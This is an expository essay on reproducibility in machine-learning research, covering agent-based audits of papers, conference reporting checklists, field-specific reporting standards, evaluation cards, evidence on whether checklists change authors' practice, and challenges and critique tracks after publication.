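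An auditor can measure such errors by including papers that people have already reproduced. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used 48 such papers from the social sciences. Their agents received the data and a description of the methods, but never saw the original code or results, and a program compared the new tables with the published ones cell by cell. Because the original numbers are known to be reproducible, a mismatch suggests an agent error or an incomplete description, and a further step traces the cause. SAI's low scores would be a serious finding if its agents had scored 95% on papers like these, but weak evidence about ICML if they had also scored around 40% on them.

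Running a study's code seems to help reviewers check it. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks, and concludes that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code. However, most of the agents' studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so re-running them took far less compute than re-running many ICML papers would.

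Successful reproductions also need interpretation. An agent that runs a paper's original code and data will normally repeat the paper's mistakes along with its results. Given the insurance team's files, an agent might reproduce both 78% and 74% exactly. That would verify the arithmetic, but the four-point lead could still come entirely from the newer model or from test questions that had leaked into training. A falsification is easier to trust when it includes something a person can check independently, such as a counterexample or a parameter count. Without that, a "falsified" verdict from a single agent is probably little more than a reason to look at the paper again.

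### Applied papers are a different population

These audits mostly sampled machine learning papers in general. papers.cool's *ICML.2026*, a list of the 168 oral papers that SAI audited, opens with a paper that proves theorems about a new kind of neural network. The ICML challenge covered the same conference, and AuditOwl's sample came from NeurIPS. Applications make up a sizeable part of *ReproRepo*'s collection, but every paper in it is there because somebody complained about the code. None of these rates can be used to estimate the failure rate of papers on clinical notes or insurance questions.

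Applied papers could do better or worse when re-run. Many are cheap to repeat because they use an existing model instead of training one, and test it on only a few hundred questions. But they depend more on private data and on commercial models that change or disappear, so an agent may be unable to run the experiment.

The ICML challenge had a rule for the second problem. If a paper's contribution was not the underlying model, a participant could replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class, document the change, and still earn full marks. This is reasonable for a paper that claims its method works with any good model, but for an applied paper the replacement can change what is being tested. If the insurance team had released its questions and code, a participant could have run both pipelines on the same open model. If the four-point lead had then disappeared, the judge might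 have recorded the claim as falsified, even though the published 78% and 74% were accurate.

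## What the reporting standards ask for

Some of the auditors' obstacles were missing details that the original authors could easily have supplied, such as the model version or a script. Reporting standards specify what authors should disclose up front. A standard may be a checklist that a conference requires, a guideline that researchers propose, or a card, which is a short form that accompanies a result. Of the standards below, the two conference checklists are compulsory for everyone who submits a paper. The others are voluntary unless a journal or conference enforces them.

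### Conference checklists

NeurIPS (2021) developed its checklist with dozens of researchers from its community and specialists in AI ethics, and took some of the wording directly from earlier documents. The current version, in the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, has 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper.

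One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. According to the notes, they should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

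The insurance team would comply if it answered "yes", printed the paired interval from its 400 questions, 4.0 ± 3.9 points, and explained that the interval leaves out variation between training runs. It would also comply if it answered "no" and explained that repeated fine-tuning would have taken too much compute, which NeurIPS gives as an example of a proper justification. NeurIPS also allows "N/A" when the information is not available, so that answer can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the authors can't answer it.

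NeurIPS requires authors to say whether they specify the data splits, the settings and how they chose them. The main text should include enough of this for readers to understand the results, and the rest can go in an appendix or with the code. Authors may withhold the code unless it is central to the contribution. But they must also say whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably. Even for closed models, it expects other researchers to have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The insurance team would struggle to describe such a path because its questions are private and it has not released code.

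The note on computing resources is probably the most demanding. Authors should report the compute used for each run and for the whole project, and disclose whether the project used more than the published experiments did, for example on failed attempts. A team that published only the best of ten results would have to disclose that it had used more compute than the published run, but not what the other nine results were.

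ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, asks for more. It wants authors to report the results of their whole search for good settings, including attempts they stopped early, and to say which data they used to choose among them. It also asks them to state whether each result is the average of several runs, the best of them, or the only one. Meeting this last request takes no extra experiments, and readers would then know how to treat the insurance team's 78%.

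ACL Rolling Review introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, in collaboration with the chairs of a 2022 conference, to replace separate checklists for ethics and reproducibility (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). The organisers took most of it from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier lists on data and experimental results. Submissions that systematically fail to answer the relevant questions are rejected without review, but a justified "no" is not a ground for rejection. Since 2025, the completed form has appeared as an appendix to each accepted paper (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). The organisers hoped that authors would take more care if everyone could see their answers.

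Both conferences ask about human raters, mainly to protect the raters. NeurIPS asks for the full instructions and pay details, and ACL Rolling Review also asks about recruitment, consent and basic demographics. Neither asks how many people rated each item, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which system had produced an answer. The insurance team could therefore answer every question about its three raters without giving readers a way to judge the "29 out of 50" result.

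### REFORMS

The conference checklists mostly concern research on methods. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for researchers in any field who use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as one about how predictable people's lives are. Nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences reviewed past errors, borrowed from three existing checklists, and agreed on 32 items in eight modules. Journals can require the checklist and referees can request it, but neither has to.

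The items on data are unusually demanding. Authors must name the population their claim is about, describe the set they drew their data from, and justify treating that set as representative of the population. The insurance team would have to say whether the 78% applies to these 400 questions, this company's customers or insurance customers in general, and defend that choice. Another item asks for a script that produces every result in the paper. One separate module covers data leakage, and another covers metrics and uncertainty.

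However, REFORMS fits many applied papers poorly. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on methods, as well as commercial prediction systems, for which they consider feedback from real use a better test than a checklist. Such feedback works well for a company predicting clicks on advertisements, which learns within seconds whether it was right, but an insurer that gives a customer wrong advice about flood cover may not find out until there is a flood. The checklist also predates most of today's applied papers. Kapoor and colleagues call commercial language models a grey area and let authors and referees decide whether the checklist is useful for such models.

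### Standards for particular fields

In medicine, the main reporting standard for language models is *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature Medicine*. It extends older guidelines for medical prediction models. Its developers used an expedited Delphi process, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds until they largely agree. The guideline has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task. According to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of health research reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model, so it applies to a hospital team that only writes prompts for a commercial model as well as to one that trains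 its own.

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) did similar work for software engineering in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. The project began at a research meeting in Barcelona in 2024 and grew to 22 researchers. They met every two weeks, invited outside experts to comment, and revised the text through June 2026 after journal review. Every author had to read and endorse all the recommendations, not just their own.

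Under the eight guidelines, authors should say what they used a language model for, report its version and settings, document the prompts and the system around it, and publish logs of what the model did. They should also use suitable baselines and measures, include an open model among the baselines, check the model's output against human judgement, and discuss limitations. Whether a guideline is a "must" or a "should" depends on which of seven types of study the authors are doing, such as testing a new tool or using a language model to label data.

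The logs and the open baseline are probably the hardest to supply, and researchers disagree about how much to demand. Baltes and colleagues compare their guidelines with a set by Navarro and colleagues for research on human-computer interaction, which gives more weight to authors' time, costs and page limits. Navarro and colleagues ask only for the prompts that matter to a paper's claims and a modest test of the model on representative inputs. Baltes and colleagues want fuller disclosure of prompts, except where privacy, anonymity or confidentiality prevents it, along with established benchmarks, traditional baselines and statistical tests where applicable. Their argument for fuller prompt disclosure is good. They cite a finding that formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, which suggests that authors are poorly placed to judge in advance which prompt details matter.

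In *SafeLLM4SE*, Ortin (2026) proposes a reporting standard that concentrates on variance. It is one researcher's proposal, released in September 2026 with free software. Papers must give a confidence interval for every main result. They should also report how much the score varies between runs, the number of runs, the stopping rule, the exact model and prompts, the date, and the number of tokens used. They can't present the best of several attempts alone as a measure of typical performance.

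Ortin lets the number of runs vary. The software runs the test a minimum number of times, calculates a confidence interval, and adds one run at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. A demonstration on HumanEval's 164 programming problems required an interval no wider than one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, needed only the minimum of 30 runs and averaged 93.4%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose scores varied more, needed 67 runs and averaged 82.4%. The difference between the two averages was 11.0 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6.

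These intervals describe repeated runs on the same 164 problems, as Ortin says, so they contain no data noise. The amount missing can be estimated from the published figures. For one run with an accuracy of 93.4% on 164 problems, the total standard error is 1.95 points, and the measured standard deviation between runs was 1.10. Since variances add, the choice of problems accounts for

√(1.95² − 1.10²) ≈ 1.6 points

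Run-to-run noise gives the averaged Gemini score a standard error of only 0.2 points, an eighth of that. An 11-point gap is still clear after the correction. But a team could follow SafeLLM4SE exactly, find a two-point gap, and publish an interval much too narrow for a claim about programming in general.

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), another proposal from September 2026, lists 16 reporting items for systematic reviewers who use a language model to screen abstracts or extract data. It is named after PRISMA, the established guideline for reporting systematic reviews, but is not an official extension of it. It hasn't yet gone through a formal consensus process or user testing. Zabaleta and Lin drew on existing guidelines, their own experience and an analysis of 888 papers about automating reviews. Among papers since 2023 that used off-the-shelf software, 38.0% reported no evaluation,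 compared with 9.3% of papers that used language models.

PRISMA-LLM requires increasing technical detail over five levels, from off-the-shelf software to systems of several cooperating agents. A fine-tuned pipeline like the insurance team's would be at level 4. Even a simple tool can do a lot of damage, for example by excluding studies that nobody checks, so Zabaleta and Lin ask for stronger testing at any level when errors could change the review's conclusions. Their most demanding items are planning the evaluation in advance, describing important configurations that failed, and reporting what share of the output people checked independently. Authors must also disclose free credits and other support from the model's vendor, information that might be useful to readers of any applied paper.

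### Evaluation cards

Evaluation cards are meant to be shorter. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting test results when a developer releases a general-purpose model. It describes the format as preliminary and its usefulness as not yet established, and suggests that future studies measure how well readers understand a card and how much work it takes to fill in. Later versions may add running speed and the cost of computation.

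*Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a separate proposal with nearly the same name. It combines a reporting format with data from test runs and information about the benchmarks. It also provides different views for different kinds of readers and a tool for monitoring what developers report. It calls itself permissive rather than prescriptive, so it is better suited to showing gaps in public reporting than to forcing anyone to fill them.

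ReproEvalCard is closer to what an applied team needs, because Pattnayak and Bhatia of Oracle designed it for multi-step systems. They presented it in 2026 at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The card is voluntary and has ten fields, each for something that was missing or underspecified in at least a quarter of the papers they had audited.

Suppose the insurance team fills in the card as fully as it can while still withholding its data and code.

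| Field | What a reader would learn | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| System type | A question-answering pipeline around a fine-tuned model | How much each step contributes to the score |
| Base model | Name, exact version and decoding settings | The questions used for fine-tuning |
| Generation prompts | The full templates | How many other prompts the team tried |
| Evaluation prompts | The criteria for marking an answer correct | How often the marking was wrong |
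| Judge configuration | The model and settings, if a model did the marking | Whether it favoured one pipeline |
| Retrieval setup | Source and date of any documents the pipeline searches | The documents themselves |
| Tools and APIs | Any outside programs the pipeline calls | Filters and routing on the provider's side |
| Intermediate traces | That the team withholds them because they quote customers | Where the wrong answers went wrong |
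| Evaluation protocol | The score is the share of 400 questions answered correctly | Whether the questions are typical, and which ones each pipeline got right |
| Randomness controls | One run, with its seed | How different a second run would be |

This card would be much more useful to a rival insurer than the paper alone. The insurer could use it to build a similar pipeline with the same model, prompts and settings, and test it on its own customers' questions. If the team also filled in a card for the old pipeline, readers would see at once that the two pipelines used different models.

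But the card has no field for a baseline, so nothing prompts the team to fill in that second card. It also has no field for the source of the test questions, overlap with the training data, error bars or the three human raters. Pattnayak and Bhatia chose the fields from an audit of prompts, settings, logs and similar materials, so the card could not cover faults outside that audit.

### Six standards and five faults

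The table compares how six of these standards address the main faults in self-reported results. "Requires" means the standard has a question or listed item on the matter, even if authors may answer "no" and give a reason. "Recommends" means the matter appears only as advice in the notes. The software engineering guidelines are the exception, because the same guideline can be a requirement for one type of study and a recommendation for another.

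| Standard | Baselines | Variance | Human evaluation | Data and code access | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Omits | Requires error bars or tests | Requires instructions and pay | Requires | Recommends |
| ACL Rolling Review checklist | Omits | Requires, including whether a result is from one run | Requires instructions, recruitment, pay and demographics | Omits release; requires licence terms | Recommends |
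| Software engineering guidelines | Requires or recommends | Requires or recommends statistics where applicable | Requires or recommends checks against human judgement | Requires or recommends prompts and logs | Requires or recommends |
| SafeLLM4SE | Omits | Requires confidence intervals | Omits | Requires prompts and test details | Requires |
| PRISMA-LLM | Requires comparisons from level 3 up | Requires number of repetitions | Requires who checked output and how they settled disagreements | Requires where legal and ethical | Requires |
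| ReproEvalCard | Omits | Requires number of runs or seeds | Omits | Requires prompts and logs | Requires |

The standards cover weak baselines less than any other fault. Four of the six have no item on whether a paper compares its method with a good enough alternative. NeurIPS mentions baselines only when it asks for scripts that reproduce their results, and SafeLLM4SE explains how to compare two systems statistically but not which two to compare. Baselines may get less coverage because their strength is a matter of judgement, whereas authors can look up and report a model version. A standard could still ask for specific comparisons, such as the same model with a plain prompt.

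The software engineering guidelines come closest by calling for an open model as a baseline. An open model makes the test easier to repeat later, but it can still be a weak comparison. The insurance team could satisfy the guideline by adding a small open model that scores 65%, which would make its own 78% look better than before.

Human evaluation has the next weakest coverage. Two standards omit it, and the conference checklists leave out the details that determine how much a rating can be trusted. PRISMA-LLM covers it in more detail, but mostly for people who check a model's work during a review, not people who compare two systems. Model version is covered most consistently. All six standards mention it, and those written specifically for language models list it as an item.

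### Disclosing a weakness and correcting it

Authors can satisfy nearly all of these items by disclosing something. The insurance team can complete ReproEvalCard's randomness field by entering "one run" and a seed, but its four-point gain would be just as uncertain. To reduce that uncertainty, the team would have to train and test the pipelines again. Similarly, stating that the old pipeline used an older model warns readers about the comparison, but fixing it would require testing both pipelines on the same model.

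A disclosure can let readers make the correction themselves. A table showing which questions each pipeline answered correctly would let anyone calculate the paired interval that the team left out. But some weaknesses are beyond the authors' control. Ortin's own completed form lists the Gemini service as it was on 24 September 2026, with no seed available. The entry is honest, but it won't help anyone restore the service to that state.

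In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied which names and numbers language models prefer. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "no" to the question about open data and code, explaining that they could not release all the code but had printed the important settings, datasets and prompts. Another team could use these to rebuild the experiment but couldn't check the original program for bugs.

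Blumer and colleagues' main dataset contains 20,000 comparisons, but these cover only 200 pairs of items, each judged 100 times with different wording and in both orders. Treating all 20,000 as independent would have made weak preferences look certain, so they counted each pair once in their significance tests. They also adjusted for the number of tests they had run. They could therefore answer "yes" to the question about statistics with good reason, but another team might give the same answer only because a figure has error bars.

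NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both tell reviewers not to penalise authors for admitting limitations. Penalties would give authors a good reason not to mention them. Omissions are already common. Baltes and colleagues cite a study by Evertz and colleagues that found at least one pitfall specific to language models in each of 72 papers on security and software engineering, while the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls. But the same leniency means authors can use a paragraph on limitations as an easy substitute for another experiment.

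Authors can also disclose a serious weakness without letting it affect their conclusion. Zabaleta and Lin looked at 118 papers on using language models in systematic reviews, all of which gave only positive overall assessments. In 52% of them, the authors also reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required. Both statements can be true, since a tool can be useful without being reliable enough to work alone, but someone who reads only the abstract may miss the shortfall.

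The first question on the NeurIPS checklist is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's results, including how far those results are likely to generalise. A team that can't run another experiment can therefore correct its claim instead. The insurance team could replace "a four-point improvement confirmed by human evaluation" with "four points higher in one run on 400 private questions, using a newer model; a small human comparison was inconclusive".

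## Whether standards and outside checks change practice

NeurIPS introduced its first reproducibility checklist in 2019, and most other large AI conferences followed within four years. Enough time has passed to look for an effect, but most of the evidence is about what papers disclose, which is much easier to measure than whether their results hold up.

### Eleven years of conference papers

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined all 56,800 papers published in the main programmes of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. About 52,300 of the papers reported experiments. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer seven yes-or-no questions about each of these: whether it linked to code, used a public dataset, explained how it split the data, included pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), and described the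 hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation.

The researchers refined their prompts on 400 papers that people had already labelled, and dropped questions the model answered badly. They then labelled a new random sample of 160 papers by hand. The model's labels matched theirs for 93% of papers on the question about code and 94% on the one about public data, but only 80% on the one about experimental settings, where it answered "yes" too often. Errors of that size couldn't produce the changes below.

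| Papers with experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Use public data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| Report at least five of the seven details | 8% | 43% |

The model couldn't open the links, so a repository with half the code missing counted the same as a complete one. More importantly for self-reported results, none of the seven questions concerns baselines, error bars or human raters, so a paper could score seven out of seven even if it reported only a single run against a weak baseline.

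### The estimate that reproducibility more than doubled

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not re-run any papers to get these figures. They took two success rates from an earlier study and applied them to each year's papers:

estimate = 0.86 × share with code and public data + 0.33 × share with public data only

For 2024 this gives 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%. (The match with the share of papers that have both code and data is a coincidence.) For 2014 it gives 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57%, or 28%. Papers with private data count as zero, and leaving them out of the total would raise the estimates to about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024. Because the formula uses the same two rates for every year, the whole increase comes from changes in what papers share. If newer papers are harder to re-run, the estimates don't reflect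 it.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the authors. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%).

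With so few papers, the 95% Wilson intervals run from 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%. The 2024 estimate would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges and 78% if both were at the top. "Reproduced" is also a generous label, since for one of the six successes the team had completed only one of the paper's ten experiments. The study's results table lists another of the six as a failure, although none of its completed experiments had failed.

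The 86% probably does not carry over to today's applied papers. Angermeir and colleagues started with 18 software engineering studies that seemed to come with complete artifacts, and partly reproduced two. They used different criteria and had to cope with retired commercial models, though anyone else re-running such work would also face the problem of retired models.

The older study found that even badly documented or incomplete code was a great help, while poor documentation of the data tended to go with failure. A team with little time to prepare its release should probably upload the code as it is and spend that time describing the data.

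### Before and after the checklists

Coakley and colleagues looked for an effect of checklists by fitting one straight line to the yearly figures from before each conference introduced its checklist and another to the figures from after. The table gives the slopes in percentage points per year, with 2019 as the dividing year.

| Detail | All five, before | All five, after | NeurIPS, before | NeurIPS, after |
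|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Public data | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Data splits | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Pseudocode | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hardware | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Software versions | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Experimental settings | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 3.1 |

Across seven details and five conferences, the slope became steeper in 15 of 35 cases, slightly fewer than the half expected by chance (p = 0.84). The researchers found no statistical evidence that checklists sped up the improvement, which had started years earlier.

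The rise began before the checklists, so something else was already changing authors' habits and checklists can't explain all of it. But the timing doesn't show what would have happened without them. The use of public data can't keep growing by 3.5 points a year once it is near 90%, so growth would have slowed however useful the checklist was. A checklist might also cause a single jump and then no further growth, which a comparison of slopes could easily miss.

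The coin-toss test is limited because it considers only the direction of each change, so the large rise in hardware reporting at NeurIPS counts the same as a change of a tenth of a point. Another limit is that ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist. Nine of the 35 cases concern details that the conference's checklist or guideline didn't cover, but removing them makes little difference. The slope steepened in 12 of the 26 remaining cases and in three of the nine removed.

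Hardware reporting is the exception, with a steeper slope at all five conferences. One would expect a reminder to have this effect, because authors can name their graphics chip in one sentence without running anything. The checklist may not be the only cause, though, since the slope also rose a little at ICLR, whose voluntary guideline doesn't mention hardware. A conference could measure the checklist's effect much more clearly by giving it to a random half of its authors.

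### Whether the answers are true

A checklist can remind authors what to report even if nobody reads it, but it is useful to readers only if the answers are accurate. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied the checklists for 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Going by these checklists, accepted papers reported eight of ten details more often than 50 papers from 2018 did. This is some evidence for the checklist, but the 2018 figures come from checking papers by hand and the later ones from authors' own answers. After that first increase, the rates barely changed from one conference to the next.

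Submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those that answered "yes" to everything did worse than expected from that trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box regardless of what their papers contained. If so, reviewers seem to have judged the papers by their contents rather than their checklist answers.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison of checklist answers with submissions, using data from the 2019 NeurIPS programme. About 40% of authors said they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Reviewers may have overlooked code in some of the rest, but the gap is large for a question whose answer is so easy to check. The answers about error bars are also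 hard to believe, because authors marked them "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although only 9% were mainly theoretical.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that published the completed checklists of all its accepted papers. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" to be poor, often because they were very short or blank. In 6% of the checklists, answers contradicted one another. This figure doesn't measure how many answers were false, since a consistent checklist can still misdescribe the paper. The organisers had hoped that publishing the checklists would make authors more careful, but many evidently still weren't.

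*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues against relying on such forms. It says that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had invented their results could fill it in as easily as anyone else. This is a good reason not to treat a completed form as evidence of a sound result, but a weaker reason to abolish the form. An honest author who forgot to mention the number of runs can add it in a minute after reading the question, with very little work for the conference.

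### Asking for code

Code policies seem to have had a clearer effect. For its 2019 conference, NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers with new algorithms. The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to 74.4%. At ICML, which also encouraged code that year, the share was 36% at submission and 67% in the final versions.

A rise of more than 24 points in one year far exceeds the long-term trend of about five. The policy may not explain all of it, because NeurIPS introduced its checklist at the same time. Pineau and colleagues also say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. Still, voluntary requests are apparently quite effective when authors already have what is requested.

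Reviewers often don't look at the code submitted with a paper. They said that code was available in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315, or about a quarter of the cases where it was available.

### Checks before publication

A false answer or a broken program stays hidden unless someone other than the authors checks the work, which takes time and often computing power.

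| Check | Who does the work | Who bears the cost | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact review | Volunteer reviewers | Mostly the reviewers, in time | Code that is missing or won't run |
| Agent checks | Coding agents, with people approving requests | The conference or the authors | Missing files, mismatches between paper and code |
| Reproducibility challenge | Students and other researchers | Participants, sometimes with donated computing | Results that fail to repeat or to carry over to new data |
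| Refutations track (proposed) | Critics of a published paper | The critics and their reviewers | Weak baselines, conclusions that the evidence doesn't support |

Software engineering conferences have run artifact review for 15 years, according to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers install and debug the programs by hand, and the work keeps growing. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) adds that conferences therefore review artifacts only once, and only for some papers. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues) found the process inconsistent between conferences and even between editions of the same one. This inconsistency may partly explain why artifact badges predict so little.

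AI agents can do much of this work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* used agents to check 133 figures and tables from 36 papers, allowing 30 minutes for each. For 68 of them, full reproduction wasn't feasible within the available time or resources. After people had reviewed the agents' complaints, the organisers sent 20 to ten author teams, 14 of them about missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and the organisers eventually closed every complaint. Unlike a checklist, this process carried a penalty, since a paper with an open complaint couldn't appear in the proceedings.

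Six complaints were closed after the agent saw that the authors had supplied the missing code, even though it couldn't run the full experiment to reproduce the result. Agents' decisions also varied between attempts. On three repeats with the same ten papers, they asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of 39 results.

The conference had asked authors to list the command behind each figure and table, and what they could not share. With blank forms, the agents asked for action on more results (28, 29 and 27) than with completed ones. Some of the extra requests were presumably unnecessary, because the authors had already explained the limitation. But a form written by the authors saves the checker time partly by directing where the checker looks. For one paper, the form included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and the agent with the form followed it on all three attempts. Without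 the form, one agent traced the numbers to their source and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

Agents that read only the manuscript are cheaper to run. In 2024, NeurIPS tried one that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. It can detect missing error bars but not incorrect ones. In a test, researchers got more favorable verdicts by rewriting the checklist explanations without changing the paper. None of these agents checks whether the baseline was strong enough. Automated baselines might fill that gap.

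### Checks after publication

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, when most participants were graduate students re-running a paper as their final course project. In the 2019 NeurIPS edition, participants from 73 institutions signed up to examine 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, and 84 reports went to review. Code Ocean, a company that hosts research software, donated computing. Course credit is a clever way to reward this work, although it favours papers that a student can re-run within a term.

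Cooperation from the original authors may matter as much as computing power. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff in which 85% of results were reproduced when the authors helped, and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, so the help itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that a failed attempt without the authors' input is hard to interpret.

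The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official track in 2026, a change that NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. Each of the challenge's 16 papers first had to pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Two of them re-examine the same interpretability paper, and another two re-examine the same fairness method. This process is far slower than the 2026 audits, in which agents covered thousands of papers in weeks, but it gives readers a reviewed argument instead of a verdict.

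*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that conferences should go further and set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Its main point is that a result can reproduce perfectly while the conclusion is wrong. It describes a prize-winning 2022 paper on training models privately, whose method, according to later critics, gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. In another case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned rival, but posted the finding only on Twitter because they thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

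Machine-learning conferences have no editors who can attach a correction to a paper or force a retraction, and reviewers have only a few weeks to find a deep flaw. Under one proposal, reviewers would judge critiques by separate criteria, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link each critique to the paper it concerns.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider several objections to a dedicated track for critiques. Main conference programmes already accept some critiques, though in the group's experience reviewers are often indifferent to them. A dedicated track could also attract petty or hostile submissions. Critics make mistakes too. One team had to revise its refutation of a defence against adversarial attacks after finding errors in its own experiments. These are reasons to review critiques carefully, and those posted on social media get no review.

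Their own test case gives some support to both sides. As a sample submission, they wrote a critique of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next token that was presented at ICLR 2025. They used the original paper's evidence and code to argue that its central claim did not hold. The critique has now won an Outstanding Paper Award in the 2026 reproducibility track, so an existing route did work. But that route took more than a year, and the critique's subject was one of the most prominent papers at a major conference.

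Under the proposal, reviewers would favour critiques of influential work, which makes sense when critics are scarce. Applied papers like the insurance team's would rarely count as influential. A critic could see from the text alone that the new pipeline used a newer model than the old one, but would have little chance of publishing this criticism.
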